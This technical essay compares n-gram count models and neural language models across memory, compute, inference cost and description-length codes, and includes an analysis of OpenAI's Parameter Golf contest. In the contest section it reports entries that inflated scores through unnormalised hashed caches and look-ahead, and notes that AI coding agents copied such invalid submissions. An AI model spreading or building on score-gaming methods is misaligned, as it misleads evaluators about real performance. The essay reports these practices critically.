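The most detailed comparison across a range of sizes comes from machine translation. *Pragmatic Neural Language Modelling in Machine Translation* (Baltescu and Blunsom, 2014) compares count-based and neural language models to find the better kind for phones, which then had 1 to 2 GB of memory. Each model was the only language model in the same French–English translation system. All the models predicted a word from the previous four. The count models were quantised Kneser–Ney tries, and the networks differed from one another only in the length of their word vectors. Baltescu later published the exact sizes and scores. The table pairs models of roughly similar size.

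| Count model: share of text | Size | BLEU | Network: vector length | Size | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 214 MB | 29.78 | 200 | 167 MB | 30.64 |
| 2% | 404 MB | 30.25 | 500 | 408 MB | 31.55 |
| 5% | 922 MB | 31.00 | 1,000 | 816 MB | 31.97 |
| 10% | 1.7 GB | 31.80 | 2,000 | 1.6 GB | 32.29 |
| 20% | 3.1 GB | 32.38 | 5,000 | 4 GB | 32.37 |
| 50% | 6.6 GB | 32.89 | – | – | – |
| 100% | 12 GB | 33.01 | – | – | – |

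Baltescu and Blunsom conclude that networks score more than 1 BLEU point higher than count models below 1 GB, and that count models score more than 0.5 points higher when memory is unlimited. At about 405 MB, where the two kinds of model are closest in size, the network leads by 1.30 points. Its lead shrinks to 0.49 points at 1.6 to 1.7 GB and is gone by 3 to 4 GB. The largest count model scores 0.64 points higher than the largest network. Longer vectors would probably not close that gap, since the networks improved by only 0.08 points between 1.6 and 4 GB.

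The comparison is uneven because Baltescu and Blunsom shrank the count models by training them on random samples of sentences, but trained every network on the full 2.05 billion words. The 404 MB count model was trained on only about 41 million words, a fiftieth as many as the network that outperformed it, so its worse result reflects both less storage and less text. A count model trained on the full corpus and then pruned might have done better. It would take about 4 GB at 1.9 bytes per word, the rate for Heafield's model without rare n-grams. Getting it below 1 GB would require much heavier pruning and might run into the Kneser–Ney problem.

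The networks were also at a disadvantage, because Baltescu and Blunsom did not compress them. The 408 MB network has two vectors of 500 numbers for each of about 105,500 words, or about 106 million weights, so each weight took up 4 bytes. Storing each weight in 8 bits would shrink the 4 GB network to 1 GB. If its score stayed the same, it would be almost 1.4 points ahead of the 922 MB count model. Compression would not have changed the result when memory was unlimited, because it does not improve a network's score.

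Perplexity and BLEU ranked the models differently. Trained on the full text, the network had a lower perplexity than the count model (115.1 against 120.4) with about a thirtieth of the storage (408 MB against 12 GB), but the count model scored 1.46 BLEU points higher. One possible explanation is that perplexity measures predictions of real sentences, whereas a translation system also needs a model that gives low scores to bad ones. Because the rankings differ, models should be compared by perplexity for text prediction and by BLEU for translation.

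Baltescu also combined the two methods by adding trained weights for the most frequent n-grams to the 408 MB network. With 3 million n-grams, the model took up 621 MB and scored 32.10, better than the 816 MB network with longer vectors. Adding more n-grams brought smaller gains. With 100 million, the model took up 6.25 GB and scored 32.55, which was still lower than the score of the 6.6 GB count model.

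A smaller experiment by Williams and colleagues avoids the two main problems of the translation comparison. They trained both kinds of model on the same 100 million words to suggest the next word on a phone, then quantised the network's weights and pruned the n-gram models. The pruned models used Katz smoothing, which avoids the problem with Kneser–Ney. A recurrent network cut to 10 MB had the right word among its top three suggestions 17% (relative) more often than a Katz 5-gram model. But the network chose from 100 candidates supplied by a separate 2 MB n-gram model, which should be counted in its total size. Top-three accuracy also doesn't measure how much probability the models gave to each word, so the result shows better suggestions per byte but not necessarily lower perplexity.

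## Matching compute, and a contest that capped bytes and time

Two models of the same size in bytes can take very different amounts of compute to build and run. Compute is harder to match than size because counting n-grams and training a neural network put different demands on a computer.

The usual estimate of the compute needed to train a transformer is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

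Two of the six operations are the multiplication and addition that each parameter contributes to a prediction, and the other four are used to calculate how to adjust the weights. Training a transformer with 1.28 billion parameters on 51 billion tokens therefore takes 6 × 1.28 × 10⁹ × 51 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁰ operations.

The formula overestimates the compute needed to count n-grams because it assumes that every parameter takes part in processing every token. For the Kneser–Ney 5-gram model of the One Billion Word Benchmark, with 1.76 billion stored numbers and 0.83 billion training words, it gives about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations. But each word adds to at most five counts, so the counting itself takes about 4 billion additions. Most of the work is sorting the list of n-grams so that identical ones are next to each other and can be added up. The n-grams of a large corpus don't fit in memory, so the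 machine spends much of its time moving data between disk, memory and processor, which an operation count doesn't include.

### Operations, time, energy and money

The table compares the transformer above, in several units, with *Infini-gram*'s index of 1.4 trillion tokens, which one machine with 128 processors built in about two days. It assumes that an H100, a GPU widely used for training, sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second (about 40% of its peak) and draws 700 watts. It also assumes that the index machine draws 1,000 watts and rents for $6 an hour. The GPU price, $21.52 an hour for eight H100s, comes from Maio's *Return to the Competition*, an account of the contest described below.

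| | Transformer, 1.28 billion parameters | Suffix array index |
|---|---|---|
| Text read | 51 billion tokens | 1.4 trillion tokens |
| Operations | 3.9 × 10²⁰ | About 6 × 10¹³ comparisons |
| Time | 34 hours on eight H100s | 48 hours on one machine |
| Energy | 190 kWh | 48 kWh |
| Money | $730 | $290 |

The transformer uses millions of times as many operations as the count model, but it uses four times as much energy, costs two and a half times as much money, and finishes sooner. Counting operations works well for comparing two transformers, but not for comparing a transformer with a count model, because it leaves out most of what the count model's machine does.

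Time is easy to measure but depends on the hardware. Maio rented machines with nominally identical GPUs in several countries, and one training step took 91 milliseconds in India and 216 in Japan. With a fixed time limit, the faster machine trains on 2.4 times as much text. Energy is in principle the fairest common unit because it covers both arithmetic and data movement, but few papers report it. Monetary cost also includes the hardware, but prices change quickly.

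The index uses less compute than the transformer in every unit except time, although it covers 27 times as much text. At the same rate, spending the transformer's $730 on the index would cover about 3.5 trillion tokens, almost 70 times as much text as the transformer was trained on. Matching compute therefore gives the count model far more training text, and a win for that model could come entirely from the extra text.

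Matching compute suits the practical claim that one method gives better predictions than another for the same compute budget. None of the four claims about token statistics requires it.

### What each prediction costs

A model is trained once but uses compute for every token it predicts. Training and prediction compute should be counted separately, because a model that takes a lot of compute to train may take little to run. Tang and Lin (2018), in *Progress and Tradeoffs in Neural Language Models*, measured prediction on a desktop machine and on a Raspberry Pi, a $35 computer with a processor like those in phones. They compared a Kneser–Ney 5-gram model with recurrent networks on the Penn Treebank and on WikiText-103, a corpus of 103 million tokens from Wikipedia.

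| | 5-gram, Penn Treebank | Network, Penn Treebank | 5-gram, WikiText-103 | Network, WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 141.5 | 56.8 | 152.7 | 32.8 |
| Correct word in top three | 36.7% | 44.7% | 39.8% | 53.5% |
| Raspberry Pi, time | 7 ms | 224 ms | 264 ms | 1,240 ms |
| Raspberry Pi, energy | 6 mJ | 296 mJ | 229 mJ | 1,480 mJ |
| Desktop processor, time | 0.8 ms | 7.5 ms | 37 ms | 59 ms |
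| Desktop GPU, time | – | 1.6 ms | – | 3.5 ms |

On the Penn Treebank, the network took 32 times as long as the 5-gram model on the Raspberry Pi and used 49 times as much energy. (Tang and Lin's text swaps these two ratios.) On WikiText-103, the network took less than five times as long, mainly because the 5-gram model was 38 times slower than on the Penn Treebank. It probably slowed down because the vocabulary has 267,000 words instead of 10,000. An n-gram model needs only a few lookups to score one given word, but to suggest the next word it has to rank all the candidates.

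On a GPU, the network was about 11 times as fast as the 5-gram model on the desktop processor. But the GPU cost $3,000 and the processor $350, so their speeds per dollar of hardware were about equal.

The networks in these measurements are now out of date. A transformer with 1.28 billion parameters does about 2.6 billion operations per token, far more than Tang and Lin's networks. Count models have changed too. Counting one n-gram in an index of 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 80 search steps, many of which may require a disk read. The old ratios therefore don't apply to a current transformer and index, and a new comparison should measure both on stated hardware.

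### Sixteen megabytes and ten minutes

OpenAI's Parameter Golf, a public contest that ran from 18 March to 30 April 2026, capped both storage and training time. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, it attracted more than 1,000 participants and 2,000 submissions. Each submission had to fit its code and compressed weights into 16 MB and train within ten minutes on eight H100s. The score was bits per byte on a fixed sample of web text. According to a guide to the rules on Mintlify, a documentation host, evaluation had a separate ten-minute limit and could use training text only if that text was stored within the 16 MB.

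The baseline, a nine-layer transformer, scored 1.2244 after training on about 7.2 billion tokens. At *Infini-gram*'s rate, the index machine would process about 4.9 billion tokens in ten minutes. Equal time therefore doesn't always give a count model more text, because a small network needs little computation per token.

OpenAI also trained the baseline for four hours instead of ten minutes. It trained on 24 times as much text but improved only to 1.2074 bits per byte. Before the weights were compressed, the ten-minute run scored 1.2172 and the four-hour run 1.1749, so the longer training gained 0.042 bits per byte, but rounding the weights to 8 bits lost more than half of that gain. Under a tight byte limit, compression may erase some of the improvement from extra compute.

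The contest analysis *Parameter Golf* traces how the best verified score fell to 1.058 by the deadline. One early gain came from changing only the evaluation. The baseline cut the test text into blocks of 1,024 tokens, so the first tokens of each block had almost no history. Overlapping the blocks gave each scored token at least 960 tokens of history. This lowered the score by 0.032, more than the four-hour run did, but took 16 times as many passes through the network. Storing weights in 6 bits instead of 8 freed about 4 MB, which participants used to widen layers and add new ones. Later gains came from a larger vocabulary, from reusing the same layers several times, and from adjusting the weights on test text that had already been scored.

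Many submissions also contained a small learned n-gram table. OpenAI's account highlights the entry that introduced it, under the name BigramHash. A hash turns the last two tokens into a slot number, and the model adds the trained vector in that slot to its usual token vector. The baseline's vocabulary of 1,024 tokens allows about 1.05 million pairs, so with 2,048 slots, roughly 500 pairs share each vector, and the table can't hold separate statistics for each bigram. The table's bytes counted toward the same limit as those of the layers, and Maio had to halve it from 2,048 slots to 1,024 to get a submission under that limit.

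How much BigramHash contributed is uncertain. The 635 submissions that used it scored 0.081 bits per byte better on average than those that didn't, but strong submissions tended to combine many techniques. When *Parameter Golf* compared only the 429 submissions with scores below 1.10, the apparent gain from almost every technique shrank to about zero. To measure the table's contribution, someone would have to train the same model once with the table and once with its bytes given to other weights.

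### The n-gram caches

A different use of n-grams produced far lower scores. As the program works through the test text from left to right, it keeps a cache of n-gram counts from the text scored so far and mixes the cache's predictions with those of the network. The cache starts empty, so it adds only a little code to the submitted file. Web text is very repetitive, for example in cookie notices and menus, so a cache could plausibly help.

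The reported gains were much larger than repetition could explain.

| Submission | Network alone | Reported with n-gram counts |
|---|---|---|
| shinegami-2002 (2026), in *0.8128 BPB* | 1.122 | 0.813 |
| aamodbhatt (2026), in *Record*, with two passes | 1.160 | 0.118 |
| RoyiRa (2026), in *Record* | 1.127 | 0.100 |

OpenAI's *Pull requests* lists a submission with a reported score of 0.00000035. The test text has about 151 million bytes, so this score would mean compressing all of it to 53 bits, or less than seven bytes.

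According to Maio, the organisers retroactively banned n-gram caching on 27 March. They gave their reasons in comments on individual submissions. The organiser valerio-oai disallowed RoyiRa's entry because its hashed caches "do not renormalize correctly" and look ahead to the token they are supposed to predict.

Both problems come from how these caches stored their counts. One hash table counted histories, and another counted each history together with its next token. To estimate a token's probability, the program divided the second count by the first. The tables had about 4 million slots for each n-gram length, but the test text has about 62 million tokens, so by the end a slot held about 15 occurrences on average, most of them from unrelated n-grams.

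Take a history that has occurred once, before *mat*, and suppose that every slot also contains 15 unrelated occurrences.

1. The slot for the history shows 16, and so does the slot for the history followed by *mat*. The estimate for *mat* is 16/16 = 1.
2. The slot for the history followed by *cat* shows 15, although *cat* never followed it. The estimate for *cat* is 15/16, or about 0.94.
3. The same holds for every other token, so the estimates for a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens add up to about 960 instead of 1.

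The evaluation program calculated this ratio only for the token that actually came next, so the impossible total never showed up. Whatever that token was, it got a probability of at least about 0.94, which is a loss of at most 0.09 bits. At 2.4 bytes per token, that is about 0.04 bits per byte, with no knowledge of the text required. The look-ahead made matters worse, because the actual next token also influenced the cache's weight.

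*Rerun of #972 with actual full-vocab normalization* (AnirudhRahul, 2026) tested how much of the gain depended on the faulty total. The original submission had reported 0.3922 and claimed to normalise over all 1,024 tokens, but it divided by the wrong number. The corrected score was 1.5134. The network alone scored 1.1474 in the same run, so adding the counts made the predictions worse. The submission's author agreed that the whole gain had come from collisions, where unrelated n-grams share a slot. The corrected version still used counts full of collisions, so this result doesn't show that a cache with exact counts would be useless.

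The submissions differed in whether they scored text before storing it. RoyiRa reported scoring each token exactly once and using only earlier text to fill the tables, and the ruling did not dispute that order. The entry from aamodbhatt made a second pass over the early parts of the text after the cache had filled up, so it scored tokens that the cache already contained. The organiser closed the submission for this reason.

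OpenAI's account describes how invalid ideas spread, though it doesn't name the caches. Most participants used AI coding agents, and when an invalid submission scored unusually well, other agents sometimes copied it and developed it further.

### Count models that predict bytes

In April, participants tried again with PPM-D, a compression method that predicts each byte from the previous few bytes and counts only text already scored. *Legality clarification*, a question to the organisers, checked these entries against four conditions from a guide in the contest's repository:

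- The prediction for a token depends only on the submission and the earlier text.
- The probabilities over the whole vocabulary add up to one.
- The program scores a token before adding it to any counts.
- The program goes through the text only once.

PPM-D itself meets all four. The difficulty was combining it with a network that predicts whole tokens. Participants divided each token's loss evenly over its bytes, so each byte of an n-byte token with probability p received a value of p^(1/n). *PPM-D byte-level scoring is not a valid probability distribution* (leon2k2k2k) shows the problem with an example of three tokens. Two of them are two bytes long, begin with *a* and have a probability of 0.25 each. The third is the single byte *b*, with a probability of 0.5. The even split gives *a* a value of √0.25 + √0.25 = 1 and *b* a value of 0.5, so the total is 1.5 instead of 1.

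The even split also gives PPM-D credit for easy predictions. In the token *today* with its leading space, almost all of the network's uncertainty was in *t*, *o* and *d*, and after *tod* the rest was nearly certain. The even split still assigned the network the same loss on each of the six bytes. PPM-D predicted the easy *a* and *y* well, so mixing it in appeared to cut the token's loss from 8.85 to 4.86 nats. With correct byte probabilities, the same mixture raised the loss to 9.02 nats.

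Over the whole test, leon2k2k2k found the same reversal. The network alone scored 1.083. Adding PPM-D appeared to improve the score to 1.032 with the even split, but worsened it to 1.121 with correct byte probabilities.

McClendon (2026), in *Non-record*, also corrected the byte probabilities but found that mixing improved the score, from 1.543 for the network alone to 1.522. McClendon attributes the different outcome to a different version of PPM-D, but the weak baseline is a more likely explanation. The same network scored 1.083 when predicting whole tokens, and splitting a token's probability correctly into bytes should not increase its total loss. McClendon's formula leaves out tokens that end at the current byte, which discards probability that the network had assigned correctly. A gain of 0.021 is easier to achieve when the network's own score has been made 0.46 worse. The scoring also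 took 9.4 hours on ordinary processors, far beyond the contest's ten minutes.

These errors probably also affect the most favourable evidence for n-grams in *Parameter Golf*. Among submissions scoring below 1.10, those that used n-gram back-off scored 0.080 better on average than the rest, the largest difference for any technique. *Parameter Golf* concludes that n-grams improved even competitive submissions. But the other submissions averaged less than 1.10, so those with back-off must have averaged less than 1.02, well below the best verified score of 1.058. The analysis removed suspicious entries only if they scored below 0.9. That cutoff would not have removed Maio's n-gram cache, which the ban invalidated and which had scored 0.964, or the PPM-D entries, which reported between 0.90 and 1.014. The difference of 0.080 is therefore weak evidence that n-gram counts improve a good network.

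The contest allowed some use of n-gram statistics gathered at test time. CodeSOTA's *How do we minimize language-model BPB under a 16 MB artifact budget?* lists an accepted improvement that included a "causal token n-gram tilt", an adjustment based only on earlier tokens. The same improvement also changed the training method, so the tilt's own contribution is unknown.

### Rules for memory gained at test time

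Methods other than n-grams can have the same problem. Maio fitted a small set of weights to each stretch of test text and then scored the same stretch, which lowered the score by 0.366. Maio reports that 95% of this improvement disappeared when the method could learn only from text it had already scored. The scores Maio gives, 1.1775 with the restricted method and 1.1602 without it, would mean the restricted method made the score slightly worse.

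A valid cache can still make a comparison unfair if only one model has it. *Modeling Vocabulary for Big Code Machine Learning* (2019) compared n-gram models with LSTMs on program code. The "dynamic" n-gram models learned from the test code, but the LSTMs did not. After longer training, the LSTMs needed 3.32 to 3.67 bits per token. The dynamic n-gram model needed 3.69 without a cache and 2.86 with one, so it beat the LSTMs only with the cache. This comparison is fair for choosing a system to use in a code editor, but it doesn't show which model learned more from the training code.

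*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) has a better design for comparing how models learn during a test. It trained a network only on artificial sequences, then had it predict real text byte by byte. It compared the network with count models that also had no prior training on real text, including a bigram model and a version of PPM. All the models read the same windows of 524,288 bytes, so they had the same amount of test text to learn from.

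A comparison between a count model and a neural model needs two conditions beyond the contest's four. Both models should be allowed to learn from the same earlier test text, or neither should, and the memory they build up should count towards their size. The contest measured only the submitted file, but a cache like RoyiRa's takes up about 256 MB while it runs, sixteen times the contest's limit. It has two tables for each of the eight n-gram lengths from 2 to 9, with 4 million slots per table and four bytes per count. A test of predictive information per byte should include the cache at its largest size, and a test of learning from the same text should count whatever the cache has read as training text.

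## Charging for the model as well as its errors

Parameter Golf capped the size of each model and scored only its errors. Description length adds size and errors into a single total in bits, so a large model is acceptable if it predicts well enough to make up for its size. This makes the claim that a neural model "compresses token statistics" precise enough to test, because we can compare the total bits needed to send a text with a neural model and with a count model.

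### From predictions to a compressed file

Any model that gives a probability to every possible next token can compress text without loss. The usual method is arithmetic coding, which Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, describe as repeatedly narrowing an interval between 0 and 1. Take the unsmoothed bigram model of the ten-word corpus *the cat sat on the mat and the cat slept*. Suppose the receiver has the model and knows that the text consists of *the* and two more words. To send *cat slept*:

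1. After *the*, the model gives *cat* a probability of 2/3 and *mat* 1/3. *Cat* therefore gets the interval from 0 to 2/3, and *mat* gets the rest.
2. After *cat*, the words *sat* and *slept* are equally likely, so each gets half of the interval for *cat*. *Slept* gets the part from 1/3 to 2/3.
3. The sender transmits the binary digits 011, which stand for the numbers from 0.375 to 0.5. All of these lie inside the final interval.

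The receiver runs the same model, sees that the numbers lie between 0 and 2/3, writes down *cat*, and repeats the step for *slept*. The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities, here 1/3, so the ideal length is −log₂(1/3) ≈ 1.58 bits. The actual message takes three bits, but rounding adds at most about two bits per text, however long the text is.

Decoding fails if the encoder and decoder differ in any detail. *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (Adams, Neubauer and colleagues, 2026) lists the model, tokenizer, history handling and coder settings among the things that must be identical.

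A real coder can also use many more bits than the ideal one. *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) describes a compressor built on a 135-million-parameter transformer. Its coder originally divided the interval into 65,536 steps and had to reserve at least one for each of 49,152 tokens, so three quarters of the steps were taken regardless of the predictions. With finer steps, the same predictions took 1.300 bits per byte instead of 1.817. Comparisons between models should therefore use bits calculated from the loss, not the size of a compressed file.

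### The two-part code and its break-even length

A receiver who doesn't have the model needs that too. In a two-part code, the sender transmits the model first and then the text:

total bits = bits for the model + bits for the text given the model

Suppose a model costs M bits more than its rival but saves d bits per token. On a text of N tokens, its total exceeds the rival's by M − d × N bits. The difference reaches zero at

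break-even length = M ÷ d tokens

A network with a billion 16-bit weights takes 16 billion bits to store. If it saves 1 bit per token over a model of negligible size, the savings match its storage size after 16 billion tokens. If it saves only 0.1 bits per token, this takes 160 billion tokens. Quantising the weights to 4 bits would cut both token counts to a quarter, provided that the predictions stayed as good.

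The formula separates two ways a network can beat a count model, by taking less space and by predicting better. A network that only stores the same counts in less space makes the same predictions, so d is zero and its lead is the same for a text of any length. If the lead grows with every token, the network predicts better. Baltescu's 408 MB network was smaller than a 12 GB count model and had a lower perplexity, so its total is shorter for a text of any length.

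Count models do badly under this code if they keep all their n-grams. Jurafsky and Martin's single-word model needed 9.9 bits per word, so adding longer n-grams to a model like it could save at most that much, even with perfect predictions. Most compact tables that keep all their n-grams take up 40 to 72 bits (5 to 9 bytes) per token of training text, and Heafield's table without the rarest n-grams still takes 15 bits. All these tables add more bits than they could save on their training text. Google's collection, with its cutoff of 40 occurrences, takes only about 0.08 bits per token and could easily save more than that.

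The same calculation applies to single entries. A 5-gram takes about 27 bits in a quantised trie, so if it saves 2 bits each time the model uses it, the model must use it at least 14 times in the text to save more bits than the entry takes to send. A count model built for a two-part code should therefore be pruned much more heavily than one built only for low perplexity, and the best amount of pruning depends on the length of the text.

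### Large language models on one gigabyte of text

Delétang and colleagues calculated how much several models could compress one gigabyte of Wikipedia text, with and without counting the size of the weights. They stored each weight in two bytes. Gzip and LZMA2 are ordinary compression programs that save space mainly by replacing repeated passages with references to their earlier occurrences.

| Compressor | Weights | Compressed text, share of original | With weights |
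|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | – | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| LZMA2 | – | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| Transformer, 200,000 parameters | 0.4 MB | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| Transformer, 3.2 million | 6.4 MB | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion | 2 GB | 11.3% | 211.3% |
| Chinchilla, 7 billion | 14 GB | 10.2% | 1,410.2% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 140 GB | 8.3% | 14,008.3% |

The largest model predicts the text best, but its result is by far the worst once its weights count toward the compressed size. It saves 14.7% of the original size compared with LZMA2, so it breaks even after 140 GB ÷ 0.147 ≈ 950 GB of similar text. It needs about 6.6 TB to break even with the 7-billion-parameter version, because the extra 126 GB of weights save only another 1.9%. Delétang and colleagues found the same pattern among small transformers, where the best model size depended on the length of the text.

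These models are old, and newer ones would give different figures. The comparison also provides little evidence about n-grams, because neither gzip nor LZMA2 is a smoothed count model. And it counts all of Chinchilla's weights against a single gigabyte, although they also hold what the model learned from other websites, books and code. The adjusted rate is a fair measure of the data needed to send this one file to someone without the model, but it doesn't measure how efficiently Chinchilla stores what it learned.

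The small transformers had trained on the first tenth of the test text. This is legitimate in a two-part code, because whatever a model memorises is in its weights, which count toward the length of the code. But it would be a serious flaw in a test of how well the models predict new text.

The totals also depend on how the sender encodes the weights. Delétang and colleagues compressed the weights of a 38-million-parameter transformer with gzip and LZMA2, which reduced them only to 92% and 89% of their original size. The weights may hold less information than that, since general-purpose compressors can miss most of the regularities in them. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) describes the choice of a code for the weights as seemingly arbitrary. It proves that asymptotically optimal codes exist for transformers, but an asymptotic result doesn't determine the total for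 a text of ordinary length.

### Sending the training program instead of the weights

The prequential code avoids the problem by never sending the weights. *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* (2024) sets out the procedure for a language model's training text:

1. The sender transmits the training program. Both sides use it to create the same untrained network, with a shared random seed if the starting weights are random.
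2. The sender encodes the first batch of text with this network's predictions, which are still poor.
3. The receiver decodes the batch. Both sides now train their networks on it and end up with the same new weights.
4. They continue in the same way, so the network that encodes each batch has trained on all the earlier ones.

total bits = bits for the training program + sum of the losses on each token, measured before training on it

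A count model can use the same code by updating its counts as the text arrives. Take a model of single words that starts with a count of one for each of the seven words in the ten-word corpus. It gives the first *the* a probability of 1/7, the first *cat* 1/8 and the second *the* 2/11. Encoding all ten words takes 31.2 bits. If the receiver had the final counts from the start, the same text would take only 26.7 bits, so learning the counts adds 4.5 bits. Giving all seven words equal probability throughout would take 28.1 bits, so this text is too short for learning the counts to shorten the code.

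*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) interprets this difference as the information that the trained parameters contain about the data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) points out that, on a graph of the loss during training, it is the area between the curve and the final loss.

Blier and Ollivier measured how much the choice of code matters for image classifiers. The task was to send the labels for 60,000 handwritten digits (MNIST) and 50,000 photographs in ten categories (CIFAR10) to a receiver who already had the images. The figures for sending the weights are minimums because they leave out the bits needed to send the labels themselves.

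| Code | MNIST, thousands of bits | CIFAR10, thousands of bits |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every label | 199 | 166 |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | Over 8,600 | Over 428,000 |
| Two-part, compressed network | Over 400 | Over 14,000 |
| Prequential | 4.1 | 45.3 |

Under the two-part codes, encoding the networks' weights took more bits than the networks saved in encoding the labels. The prequential code was more than 2,000 times shorter than the 32-bit two-part code on MNIST and more than 9,000 times shorter on CIFAR10. The networks differed between rows, but their accuracy was similar. The gap would probably be smaller for language models, because a label carries only about 3.3 bits and these data sets are tiny compared with the networks. Still, the result shows that a network can have learned a short description of the data even when its weights take up far more bits than the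 data.

This settles the dispute over how many bytes a parameter or stored entry should count for. Storing a network's weights in 16 bits or 32, or the counts in a hash table or a trie, changes the prequential total only if it changes the predictions. The number of bits each parameter adds isn't fixed either. For simple models that meet some strong conditions, each parameter adds about half of log₂ n bits after n examples, or 10 bits after a million, but Blier and Ollivier note that deep networks usually meet none of those conditions.

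Some choices still need to be counted in the total. Picking the best of 1,000 training settings after looking at the text adds only log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits. A tokenizer or set of starting weights prepared on other text can contain much more information, and its full size should be counted.

#### The price in compute

The receiver of a two-part code only runs the finished model. With a prequential code, the receiver repeats the whole training run, which for a transformer takes about three times as many operations per token as running the model. With a count model, the receiver only updates a few counts per token.

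If a network goes through its text only once, though, an experimenter can read the code length off the training log without carrying out the decoding, because the log records the loss on each batch before the weights change. If the network makes several passes, an exact code would require retraining it from scratch before every new example, so in practice people retrain it only before each new block of text. If every block is as long as all the earlier text together, the retraining adds up to about one full run. But the network then predicts the second half of the text using only what it learned from the first half, which makes the code longer.

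#### A slow start can decide the total

The prequential total covers the whole course of learning, so it compares how much a network and a counting model learn at every length up to the full text. This favours models that learn quickly. One of Blier and Ollivier's networks predicted labels better than chance after 1,000 images, but its running total stayed above that of the equal-probability code until 5,000 images.

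Count models probably predict text better at first, since they did better than LSTMs on most of Shareghi and colleagues' small corpora. Suppose the count model uses 1 bit per token less than the network over the first 10 million tokens, and the network uses 0.5 bits per token less after that. The network then needs another 20 million tokens to catch up, even though it predicts better throughout them. A comparison should therefore show the running loss of both models as well as the totals. The sender and receiver can also switch to whichever model has done better so far. Switching needs no extra bits, because both can work out which model that is from the text already sent.

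### How much counts add to neural compressors

Several recent compressors combine a network with n-gram counts. *StateSMix* (Tacconelli, 2026) trains a small recurrent network from scratch on the file it is compressing and adds tables for n-grams of up to 32 tokens. Both parts learn only from text the receiver already has, as in a prequential code. Tacconelli tested the parts separately on three megabytes of Wikipedia text.

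| Components | Compressed size | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies only | 1,572 KB | 4.191 |
| With n-gram tables | 1,319 KB | 3.517 |
| With the network | 840 KB | 2.240 |
| With both | 806 KB | 2.149 |
| xz, a standard program based on LZMA2 | 852 KB | 2.271 |

Adding the counts to the network saved 4%, while adding the network to the counts saved 39%. The second figure exaggerates the network's advantage, because these n-gram tables are a poor model on their own. They only raise the scores of tokens that have followed the same history before, without Kneser–Ney smoothing or backoff. By Tacconelli's own account, PPM, a family of count-based compressors that includes the PPM-D used in Parameter Golf, reaches about 2.0 bits per byte on English text. That is better than the complete StateSMix system, though the two were measured on different files. StateSMix also did worse than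 xz on the full 100 megabytes, with 2.130 bits per byte against 1.992.

Two much stronger systems perform almost equally well on the same 100 megabytes. NNCP, which trains a transformer during compression, needs about 1.19 bits per byte. CMIX, which combines thousands of context models with an LSTM, needs about 1.17. StateSMix's description of NNCP says that the compressed file includes about 10 MB of network weights, but Delétang and colleagues list NNCP among the compressors that train only on the incoming text. Delétang and colleagues are probably right, because the whole file is only about 15 MB. If 10 MB of that were weights, the text would take up only 5 MB, or an implausible 0.4 bits per byte. If they are right, neither result depends on a large set of pretrained weights. A large collection of context statistics can therefore keep up with a transformer at this length, at least with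 some help from a network and many hand-designed models. The size of CMIX's program should also count towards its total.

Nacrith uses a transformer already trained on other text, and reports 0.939 bits per byte on the 100 megabytes. That figure excludes about 500 MB of weights, five times the size of the original text. Nacrith saves 0.23 bits per byte compared with CMIX, so the formula gives a break-even length of about 17 GB. The formula assumes this saving is constant, but CMIX keeps learning as it processes more text. On a one-gigabyte extract, CMIX needs about 0.86 bits per byte, less than Nacrith's 0.939 on the shorter one, so Nacrith might never break even.

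The n-gram counts appear to help Nacrith much more than they help StateSMix. On the first megabyte, they lowered the total from 1.285 to 0.897 bits per byte, a 30% reduction. Nearly all of this came from a rule that replaces the transformer's prediction with the n-gram prediction whenever the latter is confident. When Nacrith mixed the two models instead, the weight of the counts quickly fell to almost zero. The counts may still be better on certain tokens despite this low weight, because the method for setting the weights favours the model with the better record over the whole text.

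Even so, the gain is suspiciously large. At about 3.4 bytes per token, it is 1.3 bits per token from counts of at most one megabyte of text, whereas in *Infini-gram*, counts from 360 billion tokens reduced the losses of GPT-Neo and GPT-J by only 0.15 to 0.38 bits. Nacrith's transformer may not have been working as well as it should. Reporting both models' losses on the tokens where the rule bypassed the transformer would help to check this. In a separate test on a government report published after the transformer's release, Nacrith had a similar advantage over another compressor with the same transformer, 0.723 bits per byte against 0.977, but the two systems' coders also differed in precision. StateSMix's 4% is therefore the more credible estimate of what counts add, although its network is far smaller than a current language model.

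### What a shorter code says about token statistics

If a network gives a shorter total code than a count model, it has used some regularity in the text that the count model missed or learned more slowly. That regularity may still be only token statistics. N-gram models generated all of Svete and colleagues' artificial languages, yet transformers outperformed count-based models on some of them, so a network can do better just by estimating n-gram probabilities more efficiently.

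The size of the model that gives the shortest code may also be informative. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) consider all programs that can run within a fixed compute limit and choose the one that minimizes its own length plus the bits needed to encode its errors. The length of that program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure a learner with this much compute can extract. The bits spent on errors measure what looks random to that learner. In practice, they search only among neural networks and estimate the program's length from the training run.

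Epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total for web text, chess games and images, and it was highest for the web text. The estimates are rough. The simple method takes the area above the final loss, as in the ten-word example, and usually gives a figure several times larger than a more rigorous method does. The rigorous method trains a second network on text generated by the first and counts only the differences between their predictions, but it takes two to ten times as long.

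One of their experiments shows why a large amount of learned structure isn't evidence against counting. Each training example came from its own randomly chosen bigram model with eight symbols. The transformer saw that model's table of probabilities, with the entries for some symbols missing, and then had to predict a sequence of 512 symbols. It first learned to use the table, and later also learned to estimate the missing probabilities by counting what had followed each symbol earlier in the sequence. Epiplexity was higher when the transformer needed both skills than when it needed only one, and the additional structure was a procedure for counting bigrams.

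Such a procedure is more than a stored table, because it works on sequences whose statistics were not in the network's training data. It goes beyond token statistics if that term means only counts from the training corpus, but not necessarily if it includes counts of any kind.

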